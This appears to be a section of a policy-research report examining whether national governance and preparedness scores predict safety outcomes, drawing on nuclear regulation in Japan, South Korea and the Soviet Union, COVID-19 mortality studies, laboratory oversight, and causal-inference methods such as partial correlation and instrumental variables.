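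Japan managed the first of the five steps from institutions to safety, since officials had noticed the danger. It failed at deciding what to do, and then at correcting the mistake in the five years it had left. Its government effectiveness score did not reflect these failures. Direct examination was little better at revealing them. An IAEA team that reviewed NISA in 2007 considered it effectively independent of the ministry's promotional arm and suggested only that the law make this clearer.

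Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission outside the industry ministry with the power to apply new safety standards to old plants. In 2016 an IAEA team found that the NRA had shown independence and transparency (Claims Journal, 2016), but urged it to improve its inspectors' skills and asked the government to make inspections more flexible. A follow-up team found significant progress, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2024 the NRA refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. This was the NRA's first such refusal, and NISA's record contains few comparable decisions.

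Critics doubt that the separation is complete. *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, objects that staff on loan from regulated companies work in the NRA's licensing departments. The rules bar them from handling their own company's business, and CNIC concedes that they are not a large share of the NRA's 1,064 employees. But their number has grown significantly since 2012, and people who expect to return to the industry have a reason not to offend it.

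The NRA's hardest test was Chubu Electric's application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, and it told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to the average. But employees had picked the wave they wanted first, then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data.

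In 2019 Chubu submitted misleading data, which the NRA failed to notice because it depended on the company's own figures. Chubu acknowledged the problem only in January 2026. The NRA's response has been firmer than anything NISA attempted. On 1 December 2026 Japanese media reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the case in the most serious of its four categories, and they expected a penalty before the end of the year, according to Xinhua's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026). So the NRA seems to be much more independent than NISA was, but that did not help it detect a fraud in the calculations. The report of the IAEA's latest review, available through the Nuclear Regulation Authority's page *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), is also worth reading for a current assessment of the NRA.

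A regulator can also become less independent. The US Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1974 because its predecessor had favoured the industry. Fairley argues in *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?* that the commission has turned openly pro-nuclear under the second Trump administration.

### Forged certificates in South Korea

South Korea also scored well for government effectiveness. In November 2012 its government disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, such as fuses and cooling fans, and the state-owned operator shut down two reactors to replace the parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the nuclear regulator found that a testing firm had falsified results for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment during an accident. The regulator stopped two more reactors and kept a third from restarting.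 Prosecutors eventually charged about 100 people, and a court found a former head of the operator guilty of bribery.

South Korea had sensible rules about testing parts but failed to enforce them, because inspectors accepted documents as proof of testing. The regulator was also weak at noticing problems, since it needed a tip to find the faulty cables. The government was much better at correcting them. It closed reactors just before a summer in which it expected power shortages, then had investigators check many thousands of other certificates. A high score for government effectiveness may have been a fair guide to that response, but neither the score nor the accident record indicated the fraud, since it caused no accident.

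### A known flaw at Chernobyl

The Soviet Union designed and built its own reactors, including the type at Chernobyl. The control rods in that type had graphite sections at the lower end, so lowering them to stop the reactor could briefly increase the power in part of the core. Engineers observed this dangerous effect during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 had already exposed other weaknesses in the design, but the authorities did not tell operators at other plants what they needed to know.

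On 26 April 1986 the staff at Chernobyl ran a test with the reactor in an unstable state, breaking several operating rules. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The authorities began evacuating the nearby city of Pripyat about 36 hours later. They told the world only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

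Some Soviet engineers had noticed the danger, so the main failure was in correcting it. Secrecy kept it from the reactor operators, and the nuclear inspectorate was too weak to force the designers to act. The state had the technical ability to fix the problem, since its engineers modified the remaining reactors of this type after the accident. Its silence towards neighbouring countries was a failure at the fifth step too, and later that year governments negotiated a treaty that requires early notice of a nuclear accident.

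The World Bank's scores did not exist in 1986, when the Chernobyl accident happened. Hanson and Sigman's estimate of state capacity is higher for countries with more tax revenue, soldiers and police, all of which the Soviet Union had in abundance. A low score for voice and accountability would have reflected Soviet secrecy, but Hungary and Bulgaria would have scored low too. Both were communist states that ran Soviet-designed reactors of another type, and neither ever had a severe accident.

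These cases show that a country with a good national score can still have a serious failure, but they don't show that the scores are useless. Capable states built most of the world's reactors, so most accidents were likely to happen in those states whatever effect institutions have on safety. Very few badly governed countries have run reactors long enough to provide a comparison.

### Letting a foreign supplier run the plant

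The main remedy offered to countries with weak institutions is a build-own-operate contract. A foreign company finances, builds, owns and runs the plant, and the host country provides the land and buys the electricity. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, agreed in 2010 to do this for four reactors at Akkuyu in Turkey. Kimura (2012), in *Nuclear Energy in Asia*, concluded that outside support could make up for insufficient financial, technical and institutional capacity in Asia's emerging economies.

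Ford examined a version in which the supplier also takes the reactor back at the end. The supplier would build small reactors on floating platforms, send the power ashore by cable and tow the reactors home for refuelling, so the host would never have to manage the fuel. Platforms built to near-military standards would cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as equivalent plants on land, assuming the plants on land kept to their budgets.

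The main objection is that a supplier can replace the operator but not the state. IAEA's *Institutional Strength in Depth in the Nuclear Industry to Sustain Operational Excellence* describes three layers of protection against an accident, all of which have to work: the industry, the regulator, and outside stakeholders. A build-own-operate contract provides the industry layer, but the host country still has to license the plant, inspect it and evacuate people if there is an accident. Its inspectors would be overseeing a foreign company that knows far more about the reactor than they do and may have the backing of a powerful government, which makes regulatory capture more likely.

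The supplier's institutions also matter. Russia, the leading seller of such plants, was in the bottom quarter of Ford's institutional ranking. South Korea scored far better and won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates in 2009, three years before the first forged certificates were discovered.

The Emirates also hired experienced foreigners for its nuclear regulator, including a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as its first head. This provides expertise faster than training new inspectors, but a regulator also needs political backing to close a plant, which foreign staff cannot provide. Turkey expects its Akkuyu plant to generate about a tenth of the country's electricity, so an inspector who wanted to shut it down would need the support of the ministers responsible for the electricity supply.

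## What COVID-19 showed about scores for pandemic preparedness

In October 2019, about two months before the first known cases of COVID-19, three organisations published scores for how well 195 countries could prevent, detect and respond to an epidemic. The pandemic then reached almost all of those countries, and within two years researchers could compare the scores with deaths. This was the largest test yet of a readiness score made before the event. Scores for reactor safety can't be tested this way because severe accidents are too rare.

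### What the Global Health Security Index measured

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the Global Health Security Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI warned in *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) that no country was fully prepared.

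The researchers answered 140 questions about each country, grouped into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment". Prevention includes laboratory safety and immunisation. The risk environment covers general features such as political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness. The researchers used only public information, and the scores describe each country at the end of July 2019.

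*Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom, which ranked first and second for pandemic preparedness, both did "spectacularly badly". Australia, Thailand and South Korea, also in the top ten, coped much better, but so did New Zealand, which ranked only 35th. By 19 October 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have more reported COVID-19 deaths per person (a correlation of 0.35).

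Baum and colleagues give ten reasons for the failure, including the index's neglect of political leadership, geography and inequality, and the gap between having a capacity and using it. The United States scored highly for training epidemiologists, but political intervention kept its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from applying their expertise. The index's makers accept that it cannot predict such choices. In *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security Index*, Rose, Paterra and colleagues compare the index to checking a building's fire alarms, which does not show whether people will leave when the alarms ring.

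That defence is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can conclude from a high score. The correlation with reported deaths was a poor test of the scores, because countries with few old people have fewer deaths and countries that test less report fewer of the deaths they have.

### Infections and fatality ratios in 177 countries

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, dealt with both problems by using modelled estimates of infections and deaths up to 30 September 2021. They studied infection rates separately from infection-fatality ratios (the share of infected people who died). The first shows how well a country stopped the virus from spreading, and the second shows how well it kept infected people alive.

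The researchers first estimated what each country's figures would have been if the country were average on factors that governments can't quickly change. For infections, they adjusted for season, altitude, population density, national income and likely past exposure to similar viruses. For the fatality ratio, they adjusted for age, income, body weight, smoking, air pollution and several other factors. Age alone explained 47 percent of the differences between countries in the fatality ratio.

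They then compared the standardised figures with 28 measures, one at a time. Because so many tests will produce some false positives, they required a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05. Neither outcome had a meaningful association with the Global Health Security Index, the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation (a voluntary review of a country's defences against disease) or the measures of health-care capacity.

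The World Bank's government effectiveness score did no better. Bollyky and colleagues found that it had no significant link to infections or the fatality ratio, and the same was true of state fragility, electoral democracy and populism. Less corruption was associated with fewer infections, and more trust in government and in other people had a stronger association, but neither trust nor corruption predicted the fatality ratio.

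### Adjusting deaths for age

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable verdict on the index. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. These include people who died of COVID-19 without a test. To adjust for age, they calculated

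ratio = excess deaths / Σ(reference death rate × population)

The sum over age groups is the number of deaths a country would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the same rate as in a reference country, here the United States. A ratio below 1 means the country did better than the reference country after adjusting for age structure.

Suppose the reference country lost 15 in every 1,000 people aged 65 or over and 1 in every 1,000 younger people. The table compares two invented countries.

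| | Old country | Young country |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness score | 70 | 35 |
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| People aged 65 or over | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Excess deaths | 19,000 | 17,000 |
| Excess deaths per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Deaths expected at reference rates | 38,000 | 17,000 |
| Ratio | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The old country's expected deaths are 2 million × 0.015 + 8 million × 0.001 = 38,000. The old country, which is better prepared, seems to have done slightly worse than the young one until deaths are adjusted for age. It has half the deaths expected for its age structure, while the young country has exactly as many as expected.

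In the real data, the adjustment also shifted the correlation between the index and excess deaths in this way, from +0.11, which was too weak to distinguish from zero, to −0.39.

The adjustment relies on the reference country's age pattern. Ledesma and colleagues got almost identical ratios with 21 other reference countries, but all of these were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Outside rich countries, the risk of death seems to rise less steeply with age. If younger people in the young country would normally die at a rate of 2 per 1,000, it would have 26,500 expected deaths and its ratio would fall to 0.64. Neither rate is clearly fairer, since poor medical care may be one reason more young people die.

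### General government did better than preparedness

The parts of the index varied widely in how closely they tracked age-adjusted deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Risk environment (whole category) | −0.59 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Response | −0.34 |
| Prevention | −0.32 |
| Biosecurity (keeping pathogens from theft or misuse) | −0.28 |
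| Biosafety (preventing accidental release) | −0.24 |

The general rating of government effectiveness predicted deaths better than the index built to measure pandemic preparedness. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation that the measure has in common with deaths, which is 36 percent for government effectiveness, 15 percent for the whole index and 6 percent for biosafety.

The link with government effectiveness also held after adjusting for national income, but the evidence for the rest of the index is weaker than Ledesma and colleagues suggest. They tested 57 measures, so they set the p-value cut-off at 0.0009. After the income adjustment, the p-value they report for the whole index is 0.0015, which is above the cut-off. Of the six categories, only the risk environment has a p-value below it. The article's confidence intervals are supposed to include the same correction for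 multiple tests, but they make the other categories look stronger than the p-values do.

The result also depended on who estimated the deaths. The main analysis used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). With estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link between the index and deaths disappeared, and only a better risk environment was still associated with fewer deaths. The sources differ most where governments count deaths badly. For countries that score below 40 on the index, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's.

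Nobody counted most of those deaths, so each group had to predict them from other facts about the country. If IHME's model predicts more deaths where health care is poor, and poor health care also lowers a country's index score, the death estimates and the scores will correlate partly because of how IHME built its model. But Ledesma and colleagues think the other groups' estimates rely more on reported deaths, which would create the opposite bias by making badly prepared countries look safer than they were.

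Three of the eight authors worked at NTI, which co-produced the index, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped lead it. Two more worked at the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, one of the funders listed in NTI's *Global Health Security Index 2019* (2019). The article declares no competing interests. The authors did publish the results that went against them, but people without a stake in the index should repeat the analysis.

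### How the two studies can disagree

Both studies used IHME's estimates in their main analyses, so the data source does not explain why their results differ. Part of the difference comes from the outcomes they measured. Deaths are infections multiplied by the fatality ratio, so if well-prepared countries had 10 percent fewer infections and a 10 percent lower fatality ratio, they would have 19 percent fewer deaths. A study of deaths might detect that difference even when separate studies of infections and fatality ratios miss the smaller differences in each.

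The two studies also measured government effectiveness differently. Bollyky and colleagues used the World Bank's score, while the Global Health Security Index has its own rating, which includes the accountability of officials. This makes the rating closer to a measure of corruption, which Bollyky and colleagues did link to infections.

The treatment of income matters too. Bollyky and colleagues removed the effect of income from the outcomes but not from the scores they then compared with them. In a simple linear model, this shrinks any real effect:

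estimated effect = true effect × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and income. If government effectiveness has a correlation of 0.8 with income, the method recovers only 36 percent of its true effect, which could then easily miss a strict cut-off. A measure that is less closely tied to income loses less, so the method may have favoured trust over government effectiveness. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this problem by including income and the score in the same regression.

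A straight-line test can also miss a curved relationship. *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (Dolan, 2022) compared the standardised infection rates of 152 countries with an index of state capacity. Infection rates rose with capacity among weak states and fell with it among strong ones. Hanson and Sigman's estimate of state capacity showed the same pattern.

Dolan suggests that state strength affects reported death rates in two opposing ways. Stronger states have better health care, which lowers the rates, but they also count deaths more fully and have older populations, which raises them. A model with both influences explained about 40 percent of the differences in these rates. The explanation is plausible, but Dolan developed it after seeing the curve and admits that it is easy to fit some curve to almost any data.

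### Reanalyses up to 2026

Better-prepared countries may look worse because they record more of their infections and deaths. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. After they corrected for this and for age, a preparedness score 10 percent higher was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths in the first 300 days, though the confidence interval just reached zero. The correction again relied on IHME's estimates. When they compared reported deaths with excess deaths instead, they found a link with the index only in IHME's data.

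Most other studies have not supported the index. *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* (Prasiska, Osei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 of them. Twelve examined mortality, and seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores. Three found fewer deaths and three found no significant link. One study is counted twice because its result reversed during the pandemic. These counts are weak evidence for which result is right, because many of the studies used reported deaths or did not adjust for age.

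Measures of general institutional quality have predicted COVID-19 outcomes better than preparedness scores. Brown, Dattilo and Rockey (2025), in *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, examined deaths in 2020, before vaccines could affect the comparison much. Because there were too many possible explanations for the number of countries, they ran regressions with many combinations of variables and looked for those that kept appearing in the best-fitting ones. The rule of law and control of corruption were robust predictors of fewer deaths, even after adjusting for the policies governments had adopted. This suggests that how well governments carried out a lockdown or a testing programme mattered, in addition to whether they ordered one.

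Brown and colleagues used the World Health Organization's estimates of deaths, the same source used when the preparedness index failed to predict deaths, so the link between institutions and deaths does not depend on IHME's model. Their candidate predictors included all six World Bank governance scores, but these overlap so much that the success of the rule of law score is weak evidence that government effectiveness mattered less.

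*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used recorded rather than modelled deaths, and covered only the 59 countries with preparedness scores and complete monthly death records from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores had lower excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but there was little or no link afterwards. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the link was not significant in either group in most years.

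They conclude that the index mostly reflects general differences between richer and poorer countries. But splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves fewer countries and a narrower range of scores in each, so a real but modest link could go undetected. The sample also leaves out most poor countries, where preparation might matter most. In a separate analysis of 2021 that adjusted for economic group, higher scores for early detection and the risk environment were still associated with fewer deaths, while the other four categories added little.

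Comparisons within one country remove many national differences, but they have not shown that preparedness scores reliably predict deaths either. In *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, Boyce (2023) tested two indices across the American states in three periods of 2020. Higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess deaths in one period, but in the first period higher scores on both were associated with more reported deaths.

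### Trust as a predictor

Bollyky and colleagues measured trust in other people as the share of survey respondents who said that most people can be trusted. They calculated that infections worldwide would have been 40 percent lower if every country had had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people, and 13 percent lower with at least Denmark's level of trust in government. This is probably because people are more willing to follow inconvenient advice if they believe the government and expect their neighbours to follow it too. In richer countries, higher trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates.

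These percentages are valid only if trust caused the difference, which the study could not show. Low trust in other people often goes with inequality and corruption, so some of the difference attributed to trust may be due to them. Some of the surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, so trust in government may have been a result of good outcomes as well as a cause.

Other studies mostly found similar results. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, which covers 213 countries, links trust in politicians and in other people to fewer excess deaths. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* finds lower mortality where social trust was higher before the pandemic. This timing makes reverse causation less likely.

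In Germany, the link between trust in institutions and excess deaths changed during the pandemic, so results from a single year can mislead. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that states with more trust had lower excess deaths in the first year but larger increases in the second and third. The more trusting states may have protected frail people at first, some of whom died later. With only 16 states, chance could also play a large part.

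Trust could improve a forecast of how a country will respond to a pandemic. But it is awkward to include in a readiness score because nobody knows how to raise trust between strangers to a target level, whereas a government can train inspectors in a few years. Trust also helps only if the advice people receive is good.

### Testing the next readiness score

Researchers testing a readiness score should choose the outcome and the end date before looking at the results. In Bollyky and colleagues' figures, Vietnam and Taiwan did well at preventing infections but had high fatality ratios, while Georgia and Qatar had the opposite pattern. A researcher who chose the outcome afterwards could call any of the four a success. If researchers test a worthless score against five unrelated outcomes, each at the usual 5 percent level, it has a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of seeming to predict at least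 one.

The comparison should also allow for how exposed each country was. Geography, like age, made a large difference to COVID-19 outcomes. Rose and colleagues estimated that, 500 days after their first case, island countries had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than other countries. Counting from each country's first case also avoids treating the virus's late arrival as good management. But researchers should not adjust for anything preparation is supposed to improve, such as vaccination, because that removes part of the effect they want to measure.

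A result should hold in more than one source of data and under more than one reasonable method before readers put much confidence in it. Rose and colleagues, using *The Economist*'s estimates, found that countries with better scores for political and security risk had more excess deaths. Ledesma and colleagues, using IHME's estimates, found that countries with better scores had fewer, with a correlation of −0.57. The studies also differed in method, since Rose and colleagues put the score into a regression alongside corruption and polarisation, which overlap with it.

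Agreement between two readiness scores does not replace these checks. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports that the World Health Organization's review and the Global Health Security Index correlate strongly, but both measure many of the same capacities.

### Oversight of high-containment laboratories

Good biosafety keeps an outbreak from starting but does little to save lives once a virus is spreading worldwide. The pandemic tested how countries respond to an outbreak, not their laboratory rules, so the weak correlation between biosafety and COVID-19 deaths is not evidence that biosafety is useless.

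The laboratories that matter most are those at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment, which handle pathogens such as Ebola. Global BioLabs, a project of King's College London and George Mason University, maps them and scores the host countries' rules. In its 2023 report, the project counted 69 such laboratories in 27 countries, including some still planned or under construction. Oversight was generally stronger for biosafety than for dual-use research, which could also help someone cause harm.

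It is less clear whether laboratory oversight follows general institutional quality, and the correlations with COVID-19 deaths can't settle the question. If biosafety has a correlation of −0.24 with deaths and government effectiveness has one of −0.60, the correlation between biosafety and government effectiveness could be anything from −0.63 to 0.92.

Indirect evidence suggests that the general quality of a country's government is only loosely connected to its laboratory rules, and is probably a poor guide to them. When Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for national income, the links between deaths and both biosafety and biosecurity shrank by more than half, which suggests that richer countries tend to score better on laboratory rules. Government effectiveness also rises with income, so some overlap is likely. But in the scores that Jang and colleagues report, advanced economies lead emerging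 ones by only about 0.6 standard deviations on prevention, the category that includes laboratories, compared with 2.3 on the risk environment.

The biosafety scores and the World Bank's scores are both public, so comparing them directly would be easy. The comparison should include only countries with these laboratories, because other countries have less need for rules about them. With only 27 countries, a correlation would have to reach about 0.38 to be statistically significant.

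Even a strong correlation would reflect published rules, not what happens inside laboratories. The index relies on public information, so a secret programme like the Soviet Union's biological weapons work would not lower a country's score. A country's inspection reports and accident records would be more informative, as would whether its inspectors can close a government-owned laboratory.

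## Testing whether better institutions cause safer outcomes

Most of the evidence on aircraft, reactors and epidemics is correlational. A country with a better government may have fewer accidents because of that government, because it is richer, because it counts accidents differently, or because experts rate governments more highly when they have had no accidents. Social scientists can distinguish between these explanations, but their methods work best where accidents are common, so the most convincing studies are about mines, factories and building sites.

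### From a correlation to a causal claim

A researcher who finds that well-governed countries suffer less harm can test the finding in five steps.

| Step | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Count the harm per flight, reactor or worker, and check who does the counting | Capable states record more of their failures |
| Use ratings of government from before the harm | Success raises the ratings, and disasters lower them |
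| Calculate how many countries the test needs | A small sample hides real effects and produces false ones |
| Decide whether income is a cause of good institutions or a result of them | The analysis credits institutions with what wealth did, or removes part of what institutions did |
| Find a change in institutions that had nothing to do with safety | Some difference that nobody measured explains the result |

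Recording errors can reverse a comparison between states. Suppose a capable state has 100 serious chemical accidents and records 90 of them, while a weak state of the same size has 200 and records 60. The weak state appears safer because it records a third fewer accidents, even though it has twice as many. Rich countries' fuller counts of COVID-19 deaths caused the same problem, and AI incident counts could have it too.

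Errors in reported deaths can be large. The share of listed Chinese firms that reported at least one worker's death rose eightfold between 2007 and 2008, according to *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015). The government had tightened its disclosure rules, so the rise does not mean that work became eight times as dangerous. Official national totals are hard to interpret for similar reasons. They show more than 83,000 workplace deaths in 2009 and just over 18,000 in 2025 (Jiang, 2026, *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025*), but the two totals may not cover the same kinds of accident. Investigators have also named falsified safety records as a key contributor to recent accidents, according to a July 2026 China Daily report, *Campaign launched to crack down on illegal workplace safety practices*.

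Researchers can reduce this error by studying deaths, which are harder to hide than injuries, or accidents that kill several people at once, which are harder still. They can also work out the direction of the error. If capable states record a larger share of their accidents and still show fewer, the true difference is larger than the recorded one.

Using ratings from before the harm rules out the most obvious way a country's success could raise its rating, but not every way. A country with dangerous factories in 2000 probably had them in 1990 too, so its 1995 rating may already reflect earlier accidents.

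### Controlling for income

Suppose that, across a group of countries, government effectiveness and harm have a correlation of −0.6, effectiveness and income one of 0.8, and income and harm one of −0.6. Richer countries have better governments and less harm, so income could explain the whole link. The partial correlation measures how effectiveness and harm vary together once we take out the part of each that income predicts. With E for effectiveness, H for harm and I for income, it is

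partial correlation = (r(EH) − r(EI) × r(IH)) / √((1 − r(EI)²) × (1 − r(IH)²))

The numerator is −0.6 − (0.8 × −0.6) = −0.12 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48, so the partial correlation is −0.12/0.48 = −0.25.

Effectiveness shared 36 percent of its variation with harm before the adjustment for income and about 6 percent after it, as measured by the squared correlations. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If effectiveness and income had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the partial correlation would be only −0.17.

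Institutions matter much less than they seemed to if income is a confounder, a third factor that improves both government and safety. A rich country can afford both trained inspectors and newer machinery. But good institutions may also make a country rich, and that wealth may then pay for the newer machinery. In that case, income is one of the ways institutions make people safer, and controlling for it removes part of the effect we wanted to measure.

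In a regression based on these three correlations, a country whose effectiveness is one standard deviation higher, at the same income, has 0.33 standard deviations less harm (−0.12/0.36). Income has the same coefficient, −0.33, when effectiveness is held constant. The full effect of institutions is their direct effect plus any effect they have by raising income.

| Assumption about income | Calculation | Effect of institutions on harm |
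|---|---|---|
| Institutions do not affect income | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Institutions cause half of the link with income | −0.33 + (0.4 × −0.33) | −0.47 |
| Institutions cause the whole link with income | −0.33 + (0.8 × −0.33) | −0.60 |

The data are the same in all three rows, so the three correlations cannot show which row is correct. A careful study should report the result with and without adjusting for income and treat the two as a range. Even then, the range is valid only if no other factor, such as education or war, affects both government and harm.

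The sample is also small, since only around 30 countries run nuclear power reactors. A raw correlation of −0.6 is statistically significant with as few as 12 countries, but a partial correlation of −0.25 needs about 63. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of that size, a study needs about 124.

### Settlers, disease and national income

Whether income is a confounder or a channel depends on whether institutions make countries rich. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) made the best-known attempt to find out in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. They could not simply compare rich and poor countries, because wealth may improve institutions and experts may rate rich countries too favorably. They needed what economists call an instrument, which in this case meant something that had changed institutions for reasons unrelated to modern income.

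Acemoglu and colleagues used the death rate of early European settlers as their instrument. Europeans settled where they could survive, and there they set up institutions that protected their own property. They were more likely to set up institutions for extracting wealth from the local population in places where disease killed them. The researchers argue that both kinds of institution lasted, so death rates among soldiers, bishops and sailors in the 17th to 19th centuries can predict how well a former colony protects property today.

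The method divides one effect by another:

effect of institutions on income = effect of settler mortality on income / effect of settler mortality on institutions

Suppose that, in former colonies where settler mortality was twice as high, income today is $1,000 lower and the rating of institutions is half a point lower. The estimated effect of a one-point better rating is then $1,000/0.5 = $2,000 more income. This estimate is valid only if settler mortality affected institutions and if it affects today's income in no other way. Researchers can test the first condition with data, but they have to argue for the second. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the main killers of settlers, malaria and yellow fever, were much less deadly to local adults, who had acquired some immunity, so those diseases do not explain why the countries are poor.

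"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" estimates that differences in institutions explain about three quarters of the income gaps between former colonies. It also finds that, after accounting for institutions, countries in Africa or near the equator were no poorer than others.

Albouy (2012) disputed the data in a comment on the article. Acemoglu and colleagues had given 36 of their 64 countries a mortality rate from another country, and Albouy concludes in a working paper on the mortality figures that the evidence for doing so was typically mistaken or conflicting. They had also combined death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers, although soldiers on campaign die at much higher rates than soldiers in barracks. When Albouy adjusted for these problems, the link between settler mortality and institutions became fragile, and the estimated effect often had an infinite margin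 of error.

The margin of error can be infinite because the estimate comes from a division. If the data can't rule out that settler mortality had almost no effect on institutions, the bottom number could be 0.01 instead of 0.5, and each point would be worth $100,000. If the bottom number could be zero, the estimate has no upper limit.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had dropped all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60 percent of the sample, despite plentiful records of European deaths there. They also found that he had classified campaigns inconsistently, and that even modest corrections undermined his criticism. Auer (2007) had tried to avoid relying on the disputed records by predicting settler mortality from a geographic model of disease. This approach deals with errors in the archives, but it depends more heavily on the assumption that a country's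 disease environment affects its income only through institutions.

In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) raised an objection that better records would not settle. They argued that settlers brought education and skills, which economists call human capital, as well as institutions. Places where many Europeans settled have more schooling today, and in the paper's analysis schooling predicted income better than institutions did. Glaeser and colleagues also objected that ratings of property protection record what a government currently chooses to do, so a dictator who leaves businesses alone can score well without any lasting rule that binds the next one. Settler mortality alone cannot separate the effects of schooling and institutions, because one instrument can identify only one effect. Glaeser and colleagues therefore needed further instruments, each with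 doubtful assumptions of its own.

The original study's three authors shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, but the doubts remain. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a blog post from the week of the prize, reports a colleague's view that many economists distrust the data, the strength of the instrument and the selection of countries. This is hearsay about the profession, but the published dispute supports the same concerns.

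If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, income is largely a channel through which institutions affect accidents, and the effect in the worked example is closer to −0.60 than to −0.33. If Glaeser and colleagues are right, schooling is another confounder, and even −0.33 may overstate the effect. Using settler mortality again would not settle the question for safety, because it would affect accidents through income and schooling as well as through inspectors. The study also measures the wrong institution for this purpose, protection of property from seizure, since a government that never seizes a mine may also never inspect it.

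### Former mayors and dead workers in China

Comparing firms inside one country holds its history, national laws and much else constant. Fisman and Wang compared 276 mining, chemical, metal, oil and construction companies on China's stock exchanges, using data from 2008 to 2013. They called a company connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the city where it was based, or had held a government post of at least that rank. They counted 1,332 worker deaths using company reports, government records and newspapers.

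Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. Connected companies were also larger, more profitable and more often owned by the state, so part of this gap could have other causes. After adjusting for these differences, Fisman and Wang still found about 0.05 more deaths per 1,000 workers at connected companies, which makes their death rate roughly three times that of unconnected companies.

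The most persuasive comparison is between the same company's years with and without a connected executive. Among firms that gained or lost such an executive, Fisman and Wang found that the death rate was more than twice as high in the connected years. The difference can't be due to anything constant about a company, such as the depth of its mines, but it could be due to something else that changed at the same time. For example, a company might have hired a former mayor because it was about to start riskier work.

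Fisman and Wang think that connections keep inspectors away. Among the firms that changed status, in years without deaths, newspapers reported major safety violations at none of the connected companies and 4.6 percent of the unconnected ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. In years with deaths, both rates were about 16 percent, so protection seems to end once somebody dies. Shares in connected companies also fell about 8 percent more than others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, as one would expect if investors thought the company was losing a privilege.

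A simple model shows why a small change in inspectors' incentives could matter a great deal. Suppose that a company that neglects safety has a probability p of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and that after one accident it is too closely watched to have another. An inspector who leaves it alone faces

expected career cost = (p + (1 − p)p) × D = p(2 − p)D

where D is the damage that a fatal accident does to the inspector's career. If p is 0.1 and D is 10, the cost is 0.1 × 1.9 × 10 = 1.9. Inspecting an ordinary company costs the inspector 1 in time and trouble, so it can be worth doing. Inspecting a company run by a former mayor costs 3, so the inspector never goes. If the government raises D to 20, the expected cost doubles to 3.8, and the connected company becomes worth inspecting too.

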